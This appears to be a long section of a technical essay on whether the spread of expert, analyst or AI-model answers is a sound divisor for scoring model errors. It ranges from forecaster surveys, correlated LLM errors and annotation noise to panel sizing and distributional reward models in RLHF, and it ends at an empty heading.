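The evidence so far concerns how uncertain forecasters say they are, which isn't the same as how wrong they turn out to be. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, examined accuracy in the European survey. Accuracy varied mostly by quarter, because some quarters were hard for everyone to forecast. Within a quarter, forecasters whose predictions were further from the others' were less accurate. That is a good reason to distrust an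 outlying forecast, but it does not show that the consensus is less accurate in quarters when forecasters disagree more.

The spread also can't show which way the consensus will be wrong. In *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), American forecasters disagreed more when public measures of uncertainty were high, but their spread did not indicate whether the consensus for growth would be too high or too low. An index related to the Federal Reserve's policy deliberations did indicate the direction. The consensus was too high by about 0.7 percentage points on average when the index was below its median, and too low by about 0.5 points when it was above. So the forecasters' shared errors were partly predictable, at least in hindsight, from information their spread did not contain.

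### Company analysts

The standardized earnings surprise, which divides the forecast error by the spread of analysts' forecasts, depends on the same assumption. *Why Do EPS Forecast Error and Dispersion Not Vary with Scale?* (Cheong and Thomas, 2011) found that neither the spread nor the size of the errors varies with scale, though one would expect both to be larger in cents for a company that earns $5 per share than for one that earns 50 cents.

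Part of the reason is that companies influence the figure analysts are trying to predict. Cheong and Thomas (2018), in *Management of Reported and Forecast EPS, Investor Responses, and Research Implications*, report that managers use accounting adjustments to offset shocks to cash flow, and do so more when the share price is higher. Smoother earnings are easier to forecast, so a small error may reflect these adjustments rather than a predictable business. The reference here, reported earnings, depends on people who know the forecasts, which is rarely true of a biopsy or the weather.

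Cheong and Thomas note in a related working paper, *Management of actual and forecast EPS*, that analysts' average error is not zero and that, unlike the standard deviation of the errors, it grows with scale. Suppose analysts' forecasts have a spread of 2 cents for each of two companies, but their consensus is typically off by 1 cent for the first and 4 cents for the second. Dividing by the spread gives scaled errors of 0.5 and 2, so the second company's results regularly look surprising because of a bias that the spread does not reflect.

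Disagreement predicts error better over time than across companies. For example, analysts' disagreement and errors were positively correlated among Japanese companies between 1985 and 2023. Disagreement may therefore help identify periods that are difficult to forecast, even if it is a poor way to compare companies.

### Panels of AI models

An evaluator who can't find enough experts can ask several AI models the same question and use the spread of their answers in place of expert disagreement. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) tested this on forecasts from iPulse AI, the investment research platform where he works. In four rounds between April and July 2026, seven AI advisors, each with a different investment philosophy, forecast the returns of 232 assets over roughly the next quarter. Ramdowar sorted the 928 outcomes by how much the advisors had disagreed and compared the error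 of their average forecast with the error of predicting no change in price. All figures are in percentage points.

| Disagreement among the advisors | Advisors' error | No-change error | Volatility expected from past prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

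The advisors' error doubled from the quarter with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most, but so did the error of a no-change forecast. The advisors disagreed about assets whose prices move a lot, and any forecast of those assets tends to have large errors. Their agreement therefore showed which assets were easy to forecast, but it did not show that the advisors knew more about them.

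Scaling errors might only require knowing which items are hard, but past volatility appeared to identify those items better than disagreement did. The quarter of assets with the lowest volatility had an average error of 7.97, compared with 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. Once Ramdowar accounted for volatility, disagreement had no detectable relationship with error. Evaluators have little reason to infer difficulty from disagreement when they can measure it directly, as ForecastBench does with market prices.

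The study has limits. The volatility advantage almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out the first of the four rounds, and the rounds overlapped in time. Half of the average forecasts were within about 3 percentage points of zero, so their errors had to be close to those of a no-change forecast. All seven advisors also ran on versions of Google's Gemini, so they were far from independent.

Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with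 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection. The study covers models from 2025 and earlier. If the link with accuracy has held, today's much stronger models may share even more of their remaining errors.

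Agreement between two models is still evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 4 percent. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, so an agreed answer is wrong about 2 percent of the time. Suppose instead that they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12 percent, and that they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those. They are then both right on 72 percent of the questions and share a wrong answer on 7.2 percent, so an agreed answer is wrong about 9 percent of the time. That is lower than either model's 20 percent error rate, but more than four times the rate with independent errors.

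Adding models doesn't remove the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) studied 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. On 160 of the questions, every model was wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. On those seven questions, a panel of these models would have shown little or no disagreement even though its consensus was wrong. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, as it was for some in Humanity's Last Exam, in which case the models share fewer errors than these figures suggest.

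Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and graded the others against its answers, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions that the judge got wrong. The same problem occurs in the example where copying the consensus scores higher than giving the right answer.

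### When the spread is a usable guide

Judges have to be fairly independent for their spread to be informative. If the errors of n judges all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 judges are worth about 7 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.9, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2. Evaluators can estimate the correlation on items with known outcomes. They can also try to reduce it by choosing judges with different training, methods and information, and by collecting every answer before the judges see one another's.

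The judges also need feedback about outcomes. Radiologists can discover a mistake they all make by learning the biopsy results. If they only compare their readings, they will tend to agree more without becoming more accurate. Economists who watch each other's forecasts face the same risk.

Asch and colleagues show how feedback can correct the spread of an ensemble's forecasts. Their method starts with the ensemble's 90 percent range, widens it by 0.9 of a small step whenever the real weather falls outside, and narrows it by 0.1 of a step whenever the weather falls inside. These adjustments balance only when the weather falls outside the range one time in ten. On average, coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target within days and within 0.1 points after about a month. For extreme weather, where errors matter most, coverage improved but remained too low even with constant feedback,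 and the gain for extreme precipitation was marginal.

Human panels produce far fewer outcomes, but an evaluator can still check their spread. On the items with known outcomes, the evaluator fits

squared error of the consensus = a + b × squared spread

If b is close to zero, the spread does not predict error, and every item should have the same divisor. If b is clearly positive, √(a + b × squared spread) is a better divisor than the spread alone, because a includes the shared error that does not vary with the spread. The evaluator should repeat the check on new items, since the relationship may change. The checked items should also resemble the rest. For example, doctors mostly biopsy suspicious tumors, so biopsy results provide little evidence about errors on tumors that everyone considered harmless.

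In the example with a shared error of 5 and a spread of 1, the fitted divisor would be about 5 if the other items had similar shared errors. The model that was exactly right would then be scored as one standard deviation off instead of five. The model that copied the consensus would still score 0 and rank first.

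## What expert disagreement consists of and how many raters it takes to measure

Five experts might disagree because one wasn't paying attention, because the question was badly worded, or because they hold different values, and the standard deviation of their answers can be the same in each case. Dividing a model's error by that standard deviation makes the most sense when the experts are about equally competent and their answers vary at random around the right one. When they disagree for another reason, the evaluator usually has a better option.

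### Five sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater clicks through the last items without reading them | Remove the answers |
| Differing skill | A trainee misses a fracture that a specialist sees | Give the specialist more weight |
| Ambiguous wording | A question asks for a dose without saying whether it means per tablet or per day | Rewrite the question |
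| Missing information | Doctors have to choose a dose without knowing the patient's weight | Supply the information |
| Differing values | People disagree about whether a joke is offensive | Keep all the answers in the target |

Dividing a model's error by the experts' standard deviation does not fix ambiguous wording, just as it does not fix a wrong answer key. Suppose two doctors think a question means the dose per tablet and answer 10 mg, while two others think it means the dose per day and answer 30 mg. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 11.5. A model that answers 30 has a scaled error of 0.9, which looks acceptable. But a model that answers 20 has a scaled error of 0, although 20 is wrong on either reading.

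Evaluators sometimes leave out information on purpose to see whether the model asks for it. These omissions don't need to be fixed, and the reference answer should be to ask for the missing information.

Differences in values belong in the target, for example as a soft label, but some raters also make mistakes on questions of value. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study in which the evaluator checks whether clearer instructions would resolve each disagreement. They warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, since rigid rules can stop raters from using their ordinary understanding. To reduce carelessness, Chew and colleagues suggest shorter sessions, a random order of items, and a check for raters who answer too fast.

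### Separating the sources

Chew and colleagues treat a label as a measurement with several sources of error. In simplified form, the tendency of rater i to give a certain label to item j on occasion t is

yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μ is the truth that all raters share, δ is the rater's own stable interpretation of the item, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the rater's general bias, and σ is momentary noise such as fatigue.

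Repeated ratings can separate these terms. If a rater calls a remark offensive on Monday and harmless on Friday, the difference is momentary noise. If one rater calls it offensive both times and another calls it harmless both times, the stable difference between them is bias if the first rater is stricter about everything, and interpretation if they differ only on remarks of this kind. If most raters get an item wrong or keep changing their minds, the item is difficult.

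The framework's first test used the 500 inference items whose four annotators explained their labels and judged the explanations two months later. Chew and colleagues used two definitions of an error, a label that differed from the consensus and a label whose explanation the annotator later rejected. The table shows how many times higher the odds of an error were for an item or annotator one standard deviation above average.

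| | Differs from the consensus | Annotator later rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Annotator | 1.35 | 3.29 |

Errors depended mostly on the item when measured against the consensus, but almost entirely on the annotator when measured against the annotators' own later judgment. The odds of an error against the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items, those for which annotators had accepted more than one label as valid. But annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on these items (0.68 times the odds). This suggests that many of them had a stable reading of an ambiguous item and hadn't just made a mistake. The ninefold difference is partly a result of how the study defined ambiguity, because it used the annotators' own judgments to decide which items were ambiguous.

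Chew and colleagues also analyzed who accepted whose labels. They concluded that the task is closer to one in which each annotator has a defensible truth than to one with a single shared truth, but the evidence for this is weak. Their formal criterion requires differences between labelers and between particular pairs of people to be much larger than differences between items, but the variances were 0.02 for labelers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between the people judging the labels, and it could simply reflect how lenient each person was. All these estimates come from only four people, and the researchers acknowledge that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut.

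The estimate of momentary noise is the least convincing, since no annotator labeled the same item twice. The study instead scored each label by two definitions of error and treated the results as if they came from two occasions. The framework is still useful for planning, because it shows that an evaluator needs several raters to label the same items and each rater to label some items twice.

### Physicians grading medical answers

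The best evidence about missing information comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. Physicians judged whether a model's answer met a criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases.

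For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible (missing context or ambiguous phrasing) | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only irreducible (the medicine itself is uncertain) | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Disagreement was about twice as high when information was missing or unclear, while irreducible medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. The confidence interval for irreducible uncertainty still includes disagreement rates of up to about 16 percent. In a separate comparison, physicians disagreed on 35.3 percent of cases without enough context and 25.8 percent of cases with enough.

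This doesn't show that physicians agree about uncertain medicine. They were judging whether an answer met a criterion, and two physicians who are unsure about a treatment can easily agree that the answer admitted the uncertainty. The comparison also doesn't account for how hard the criteria were to apply, which may have differed between groups.

If the result holds, dividing errors by the physicians' spread would do nearly the opposite of what its defenders would want. The evaluator would be most lenient on badly specified cases, which could be fixed, and no more lenient than usual where the medicine is uncertain.

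Repair would remove only part of the disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explains about 3 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disagreement from the text of each case, but their language-based models did no better than chance. Evaluators therefore can't easily save money by guessing which items are contested and collecting extra ratings only for those.

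Correcting for strict and lenient physicians would also achieve little. Physicians' leniency explained 2.4 percent of the variance in the judgments, and dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent includes real differences in quality that both physicians noticed, because the regression has no term for the answer being judged. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore overstate the noise when they attribute all of the remainder to noise in how physicians judged particular cases. The disagreement rate gives a better estimate of the noise, about 60 percent of the variance. If two yes-or-no judgments differ 22 percent of the time, the variance within cases is half that, 0.11, out of a total of 0.18.

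We don't know how much of this disagreement is momentary noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. In a breast biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again repeated their diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

### How many raters a spread needs

Even when dividing by the spread is appropriate, a small panel measures the spread badly. Suppose experts' ratings of an item follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, and the evaluator computes the standard deviation s from n ratings. Then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It follows that s has a standard deviation, as a share of σ, of

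√(1 − c²), where c = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

Here c is the average value of s/σ, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With three raters, c is 0.886 and the relative error is 46 percent. With ten, c is 0.973 and the error is 23 percent. If the true spread is 10, three raters will give an estimate below 5 about 22 percent of the time and above 15 about 11 percent of the time.

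Underestimates do more damage than overestimates because the spread is the divisor. With three raters, the expected squared z-score is infinite, even for a model that always gives the true value. The reason is that very small values of s² are not rare enough. For three raters, the chance that s²/σ² is below a small number t is approximately t. We can therefore add up how much each range of values contributes to the average:

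- There is about a 1 percent chance that s²/σ² falls between 0.01 and 0.02. Dividing by s² instead of σ² then makes the squared z-score 50 to 100 times too large, which adds about 0.7 to the average inflation.
- There is about a 0.5 percent chance that it falls between 0.005 and 0.01. The squared z-score is then 100 to 200 times too large, which adds about 0.7 again.
- Each further halving of the range halves the probability and doubles the inflation, so it adds another 0.7. The halvings never end, so the total is infinite.

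With n raters, where n is greater than three, the average inflation of the squared z-score is (n − 1)/(n − 3). The average inflation of the unsquared scaled error is finite even with three raters, but large.

| Raters | Relative error of the spread | Average inflation of the scaled error | Average inflation of its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 1.77 | infinite |
| 5 | 34% | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 23% | 1.09 | 1.29 |
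| 30 | 13% | 1.03 | 1.07 |

In practice, an infinite expectation means that a few items dominate the score by chance. Suppose 100 items all have the same true spread and three raters each. The smallest sample variance will typically be about a hundredth of the median one. A squared error on that item then counts about 100 times as much as the same error on the median item, even though both items have the same true spread.

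Small panels also make it hard to tell which items are more contested than others. If the true spreads vary by 30 percent around their average, true differences between items account for less than a quarter of the variance in the measured spreads with three raters, and about 60 percent with ten. Pooling similar items to estimate one shared spread is much more precise. Three ratings on each of 100 such items provide 200 degrees of freedom, which reduces the error of the shared spread to about 5 percent.

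With yes-or-no labels, small panels often miss disagreement. If 80 percent of physicians would say an answer meets a criterion, two physicians agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the measured spread is zero. Five physicians are still unanimous 33 percent of the time. In the HealthBench data, 94 percent of cases had exactly two graders, so the spread on a single case would be almost useless as a divisor.

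Even when kappa is high, some of the items raters agree on may be hard ones where their answers matched by chance. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) assumes that raters always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. Suppose two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.8. Two coin tosses match half the time, so the 100 disagreements imply that about 100 of the 900 agreements, or 11 percent, are also hard items. Now suppose five raters are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items. Kappa is only about 0.64, but with 95 percent confidence at most 5 percent of the unanimous items are hard, because five coin tosses all match only one time in 16. The coin toss is a simplification, but it shows why an evaluator needs more than two raters to set aside a group of uncontested items.

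### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Few evaluators can afford ten raters for every item in a large benchmark. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used simulations to find how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and raters. The simulator draws a distribution of human answers for each item, based on real datasets on topics such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. Model A's answers come from the same distribution as the human answers, and model B's come from a version with added noise. The researchers checked how many labels it took to show reliably that A is better.

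The table shows the smallest total that produced a statistically significant result when noise made up 30 percent of model B's distribution. The number of raters per item is in parentheses.

| Dataset | Accuracy against the most common answer | Manhattan distance from all the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

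For measuring accuracy, the best use of the budget was usually to have one or two raters label as many items as possible, while for measuring the distance between distributions, it was to have many raters label few items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. They add that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough if evaluators divide them well between items and raters. A panel of three to five is therefore often a poor compromise, with more raters per item than accuracy requires but too few to measure the distribution.

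The very large panels in the table should not be taken literally. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 labels cover only eight items. Eight are enough in the simulation because model B has the same share of noise on every item. Real models often fail on particular kinds of item, and a test with eight items would miss most of these failures. Each simulated model also answers an item as many times as there are raters, so part of the benefit of a larger panel comes from extra model answers, which cost far less than human ones.

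The study's confidence intervals also support smaller panels. For the three datasets in the table, the intervals for the Manhattan distance were narrowest with five to seven raters. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of noise or check the results by collecting new ratings.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) supports the general warning about small panels. It reports that, for many common metrics, even 5 to 10 responses per item from each model and each group of human raters are too few for reliable significance tests. Even the few existing test sets that publish several people's separate answers to each item did not have enough responses. Both studies are about comparing models, and neither tested scaled errors.

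### Learning from each rater's record

An evaluator who can't add raters can still learn about each rater from the many items that rater labels. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a model from educational testing that estimates the quality of each output together with each rater's severity and tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. If the raters' assignments overlap enough, this kind of model can distinguish a severe rater from one who happened to receive poor outputs, which a per-rater z-score can't do.

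Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a statistical model to adjust for differences among raters in 15 people's ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including human writers. Before the adjustment, T5 had the highest average rating of the AI models. Afterward, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. This shows that adjusting for raters can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is better. The adjusted scores may not be on a common scale because they fitted the statistical model to each source separately. Many summaries also had only one rater.

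*STABLEVAL* goes further by estimating the pattern of each rater's mistakes. It assumes that each answer has a true level of correctness, such as wrong, partly right or right. For each rater, it estimates the probability of giving each label at each true level. It starts from the majority vote and then alternates between two steps until the results settle:

1. Given the current estimates of the raters' mistakes, calculate the probability that each answer belongs to each level.
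2. Given those probabilities, update the estimates of the raters' mistakes.

The model under evaluation then receives the expected credit for each answer. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone rates it. A rater who is correct 90 percent of the time calls it right, and two raters who are each correct 60 percent of the time call it wrong. The probability that it is right is

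(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8

The majority vote would give no credit, while *STABLEVAL* gives 0.8. The 1979 Dawid–Skene method estimates raters' mistakes in a similar way but would round the result to full credit.

The main test of *STABLEVAL* measured how much the ranking of AI systems changes when the evaluator uses only some of the raters. On MT-Bench, with 65 raters and six systems, the standard deviation of a system's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under *STABLEVAL*. These differences are small, and the methods ranked the systems in the same order when they used all the raters. On two other datasets, the ranking never changed under any method, but each dataset had only two systems to rank. On a set of 39 medical summaries with two raters, *STABLEVAL* was less stable than majority vote (0.59 against 0.50).

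Simulated data make it possible to check the scores against the truth.

| Mean squared error of the scores (thousandths) | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | *STABLEVAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| Five labels per item | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Nine labels per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% of raters adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

*STABLEVAL* clearly beat majority vote when many raters were adversarial, but did worse with three labels per item, a common number in practice. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in all four settings. The paper's stated goal is a stable ranking rather than accurate labels. Stability alone is a weak goal, because a ranking can be stable without reflecting how well the systems perform.

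The method also assumes that raters make mistakes independently among answers with the same true level, which fails when they share an error. Because it assumes each answer has one true level, it treats a rater with unusual values as inaccurate. It therefore suits disagreement that comes from carelessness or differing skill, but not disagreement about values.

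## Disagreement in reward models and training rewards

Developers face the same choice in training, which often relies on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The developer then trains a language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model learns a 60/40 vote as if it were unanimous, training will push the language model as hard toward an answer that 40 percent of people would reject as toward one that everyone prefers.

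### A divided vote in the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two rewards into the probability P that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The reward gap is d = ln(P / (1 − P)), so a 60 percent preference implies a gap of 0.41 and a 99 percent preference implies a gap of 4.6.

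Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the cross-entropy between P and the label p:

loss = −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is P − p. With a soft label of 0.60, training widens the gap only until P reaches 0.60. A hard label sets p = 1 for the majority answer. P never quite reaches 1, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

| Reward gap | Probability P | Loss with hard label | Loss with 60/40 soft label |
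|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.01 |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes that the loss may therefore have no minimum, and adds a penalty on large rewards to give it one. Real training also stops after a while, and a reward model can't memorize every pair. If it sees many similar pairs that each split people 60/40 in favor of A, it learns how often the label favors A. With three raters per pair, the majority favors A about 65 percent of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.61. With 101 raters, it does so about 98 percent of the time, and the gap is about 3.9. The majority label exaggerates the split more as the panel grows, even though a larger panel measures the split more accurately.

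Treating every vote as a separate training example avoids this. With six votes for A and four for B, the total loss is ten times the loss for a soft label of 0.60, so both methods lead to the same gap.

### Strength of preference and distributions of rewards

A vote share doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer an answer. A gets 100 percent of the vote if ten raters all slightly prefer it, but only 60 percent if six strongly prefer A and four strongly prefer B. Some developers ask raters how strong their preference is and subtract a margin m from the gap before computing P, with a larger m for stronger preferences. At a gap of 2, the pressure to widen the gap is 0.12 without a margin and 0.38 with a margin of 1.5. The margin separates answers more when the preference is strong, but it doesn't limit the gap when the preference is weak or the vote is divided.

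Another approach is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that represents how much people differ about it. If the two rewards are independent and normally distributed, then

P = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the gap divided by a combined spread, but the reward model has to learn the spread as well as the gap. A single vote share can't determine both, since a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10 each give 60 percent.

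Strength of preference helps tell them apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume in *Diverging Preferences* that a rater reports a tie if the difference in reward is below 0.5, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference if it is above 1.5. When the mean difference is 1, the spread greatly changes the predicted votes.

| Predicted votes | Combined spread 0.5 | Combined spread 2 |
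|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 68% | 20% |
| Tie | 16% | 17% |
| B better | 0% | 23% |

Their version also lets the two rewards be correlated during training, because raters tend to give similar answers similar rewards.

### How reward models handle contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose makers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair scored both answers from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This definition covered 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

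To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes. Length was the most common, in 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Format was a cause in 20 and 32 percent, an underspecified prompt in 20 and 22 percent, and errors in the answers in 14 and 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not from raters' mistakes. Their reading shows that the answers differed in ways that reasonable people could judge differently, but some of the disagreement could still be momentary noise.

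They then trained several kinds of reward model on each dataset, all based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested them on 500 new pairs. Accuracy is how often the reward model's preference matched an individual rater's. Detection is the probability that the model ranked a pair whose raters significantly preferred opposite answers as more contested than a pair whose raters agreed. Guessing would score 0.5 on detection.

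| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, without strength of preference | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, with strength of preference | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
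| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry model less confident, as the theory predicts. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most raters called a tie. But its confidence fell on all kinds of pairs, and it got no better at identifying contested ones. This is partly because a single reward per answer can't distinguish raters who are split 50/50 and feel strongly from raters who are indifferent, since both imply a reward gap of zero.

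The reward models gave clearly different scores to the two answers in a contested pair. One model, trained to predict the combined 1-to-5 scores on HelpSteer2, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, 1.34 when raters significantly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. Two much larger public reward models also failed to detect contested pairs on MultiPref, scoring 0.494 and 0.400 at that task.

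Predicting a spread clearly helped, but a detection score of 0.615 still means getting the order wrong nearly two times in five. That may be good enough to find a batch of prompts for people to review, but it isn't good enough to decide that a particular answer is contested.

When annotators split 60/40 on a pair of responses, a reward model gets the same accuracy whether it scores the majority's choice 0.41 or 5 points higher than the other. A developer who cares about divided votes should therefore also report the model's cross-entropy against those votes.

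LLM judges have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref, and it picked a winner on 73 percent of the pairs where raters agreed and 76 percent of the pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite answers. When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and it lost in five. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. This makes sense if the developer chose to have the model refuse or ask for clarification,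 but someone still has to test whether that policy works well.

### What a vote share leaves out

A reward model that predicted every vote share exactly could still favor bad responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues study "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but a minority of users need that information.

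Suppose 80 percent of students lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning it gives students an average benefit of 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But 80 percent vote against it, so a perfectly fitted reward model scores that answer 1.39 lower than the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. If the hidden differences are random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the Bradley–Terry ranking is normally right.

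They also prove that, when every pair of answers is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average vote share against the others. This ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 55 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A gets 55 percent of the vote against each of the others, so its average is 55 percent. B gets 45 percent against A and 100 percent against C, so its average is 72.5 percent. B gets the higher reward even though most raters rank A first, and removing C from the data would put A ahead. Raters can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences under this rule.

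In a practical test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which standard applied to each pair. They measured how much of the variance in reward was explained by the text of the answers. The share was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for one trained on both, so the predicted spread in reward reflected the conflict between the two standards.

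They also checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick chatbots). A risk-averse version scored each answer by the first percentile of its predicted rewards instead of the mean.

| Reward model trained on both halves | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
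| Mean and spread, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities of fixed reward levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities of fixed reward levels, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution gave slightly worse results until the developer used the spread to penalize contested answers, scoring each by its first percentile. For a normal distribution, that is μ − 2.33σ, so an answer with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1.5 scores −1.5, while one with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2 scores 0.5. Disagreement lowers an answer's score here, whereas dividing an error by the experts' spread makes the error count for less. The penalty suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but it would be a bad rule for the Pell Grant example, where the contested answer is the valuable one. The experiment tested only the reward models' preferences, not chatbots trained with them.

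### Disagreement among reward models

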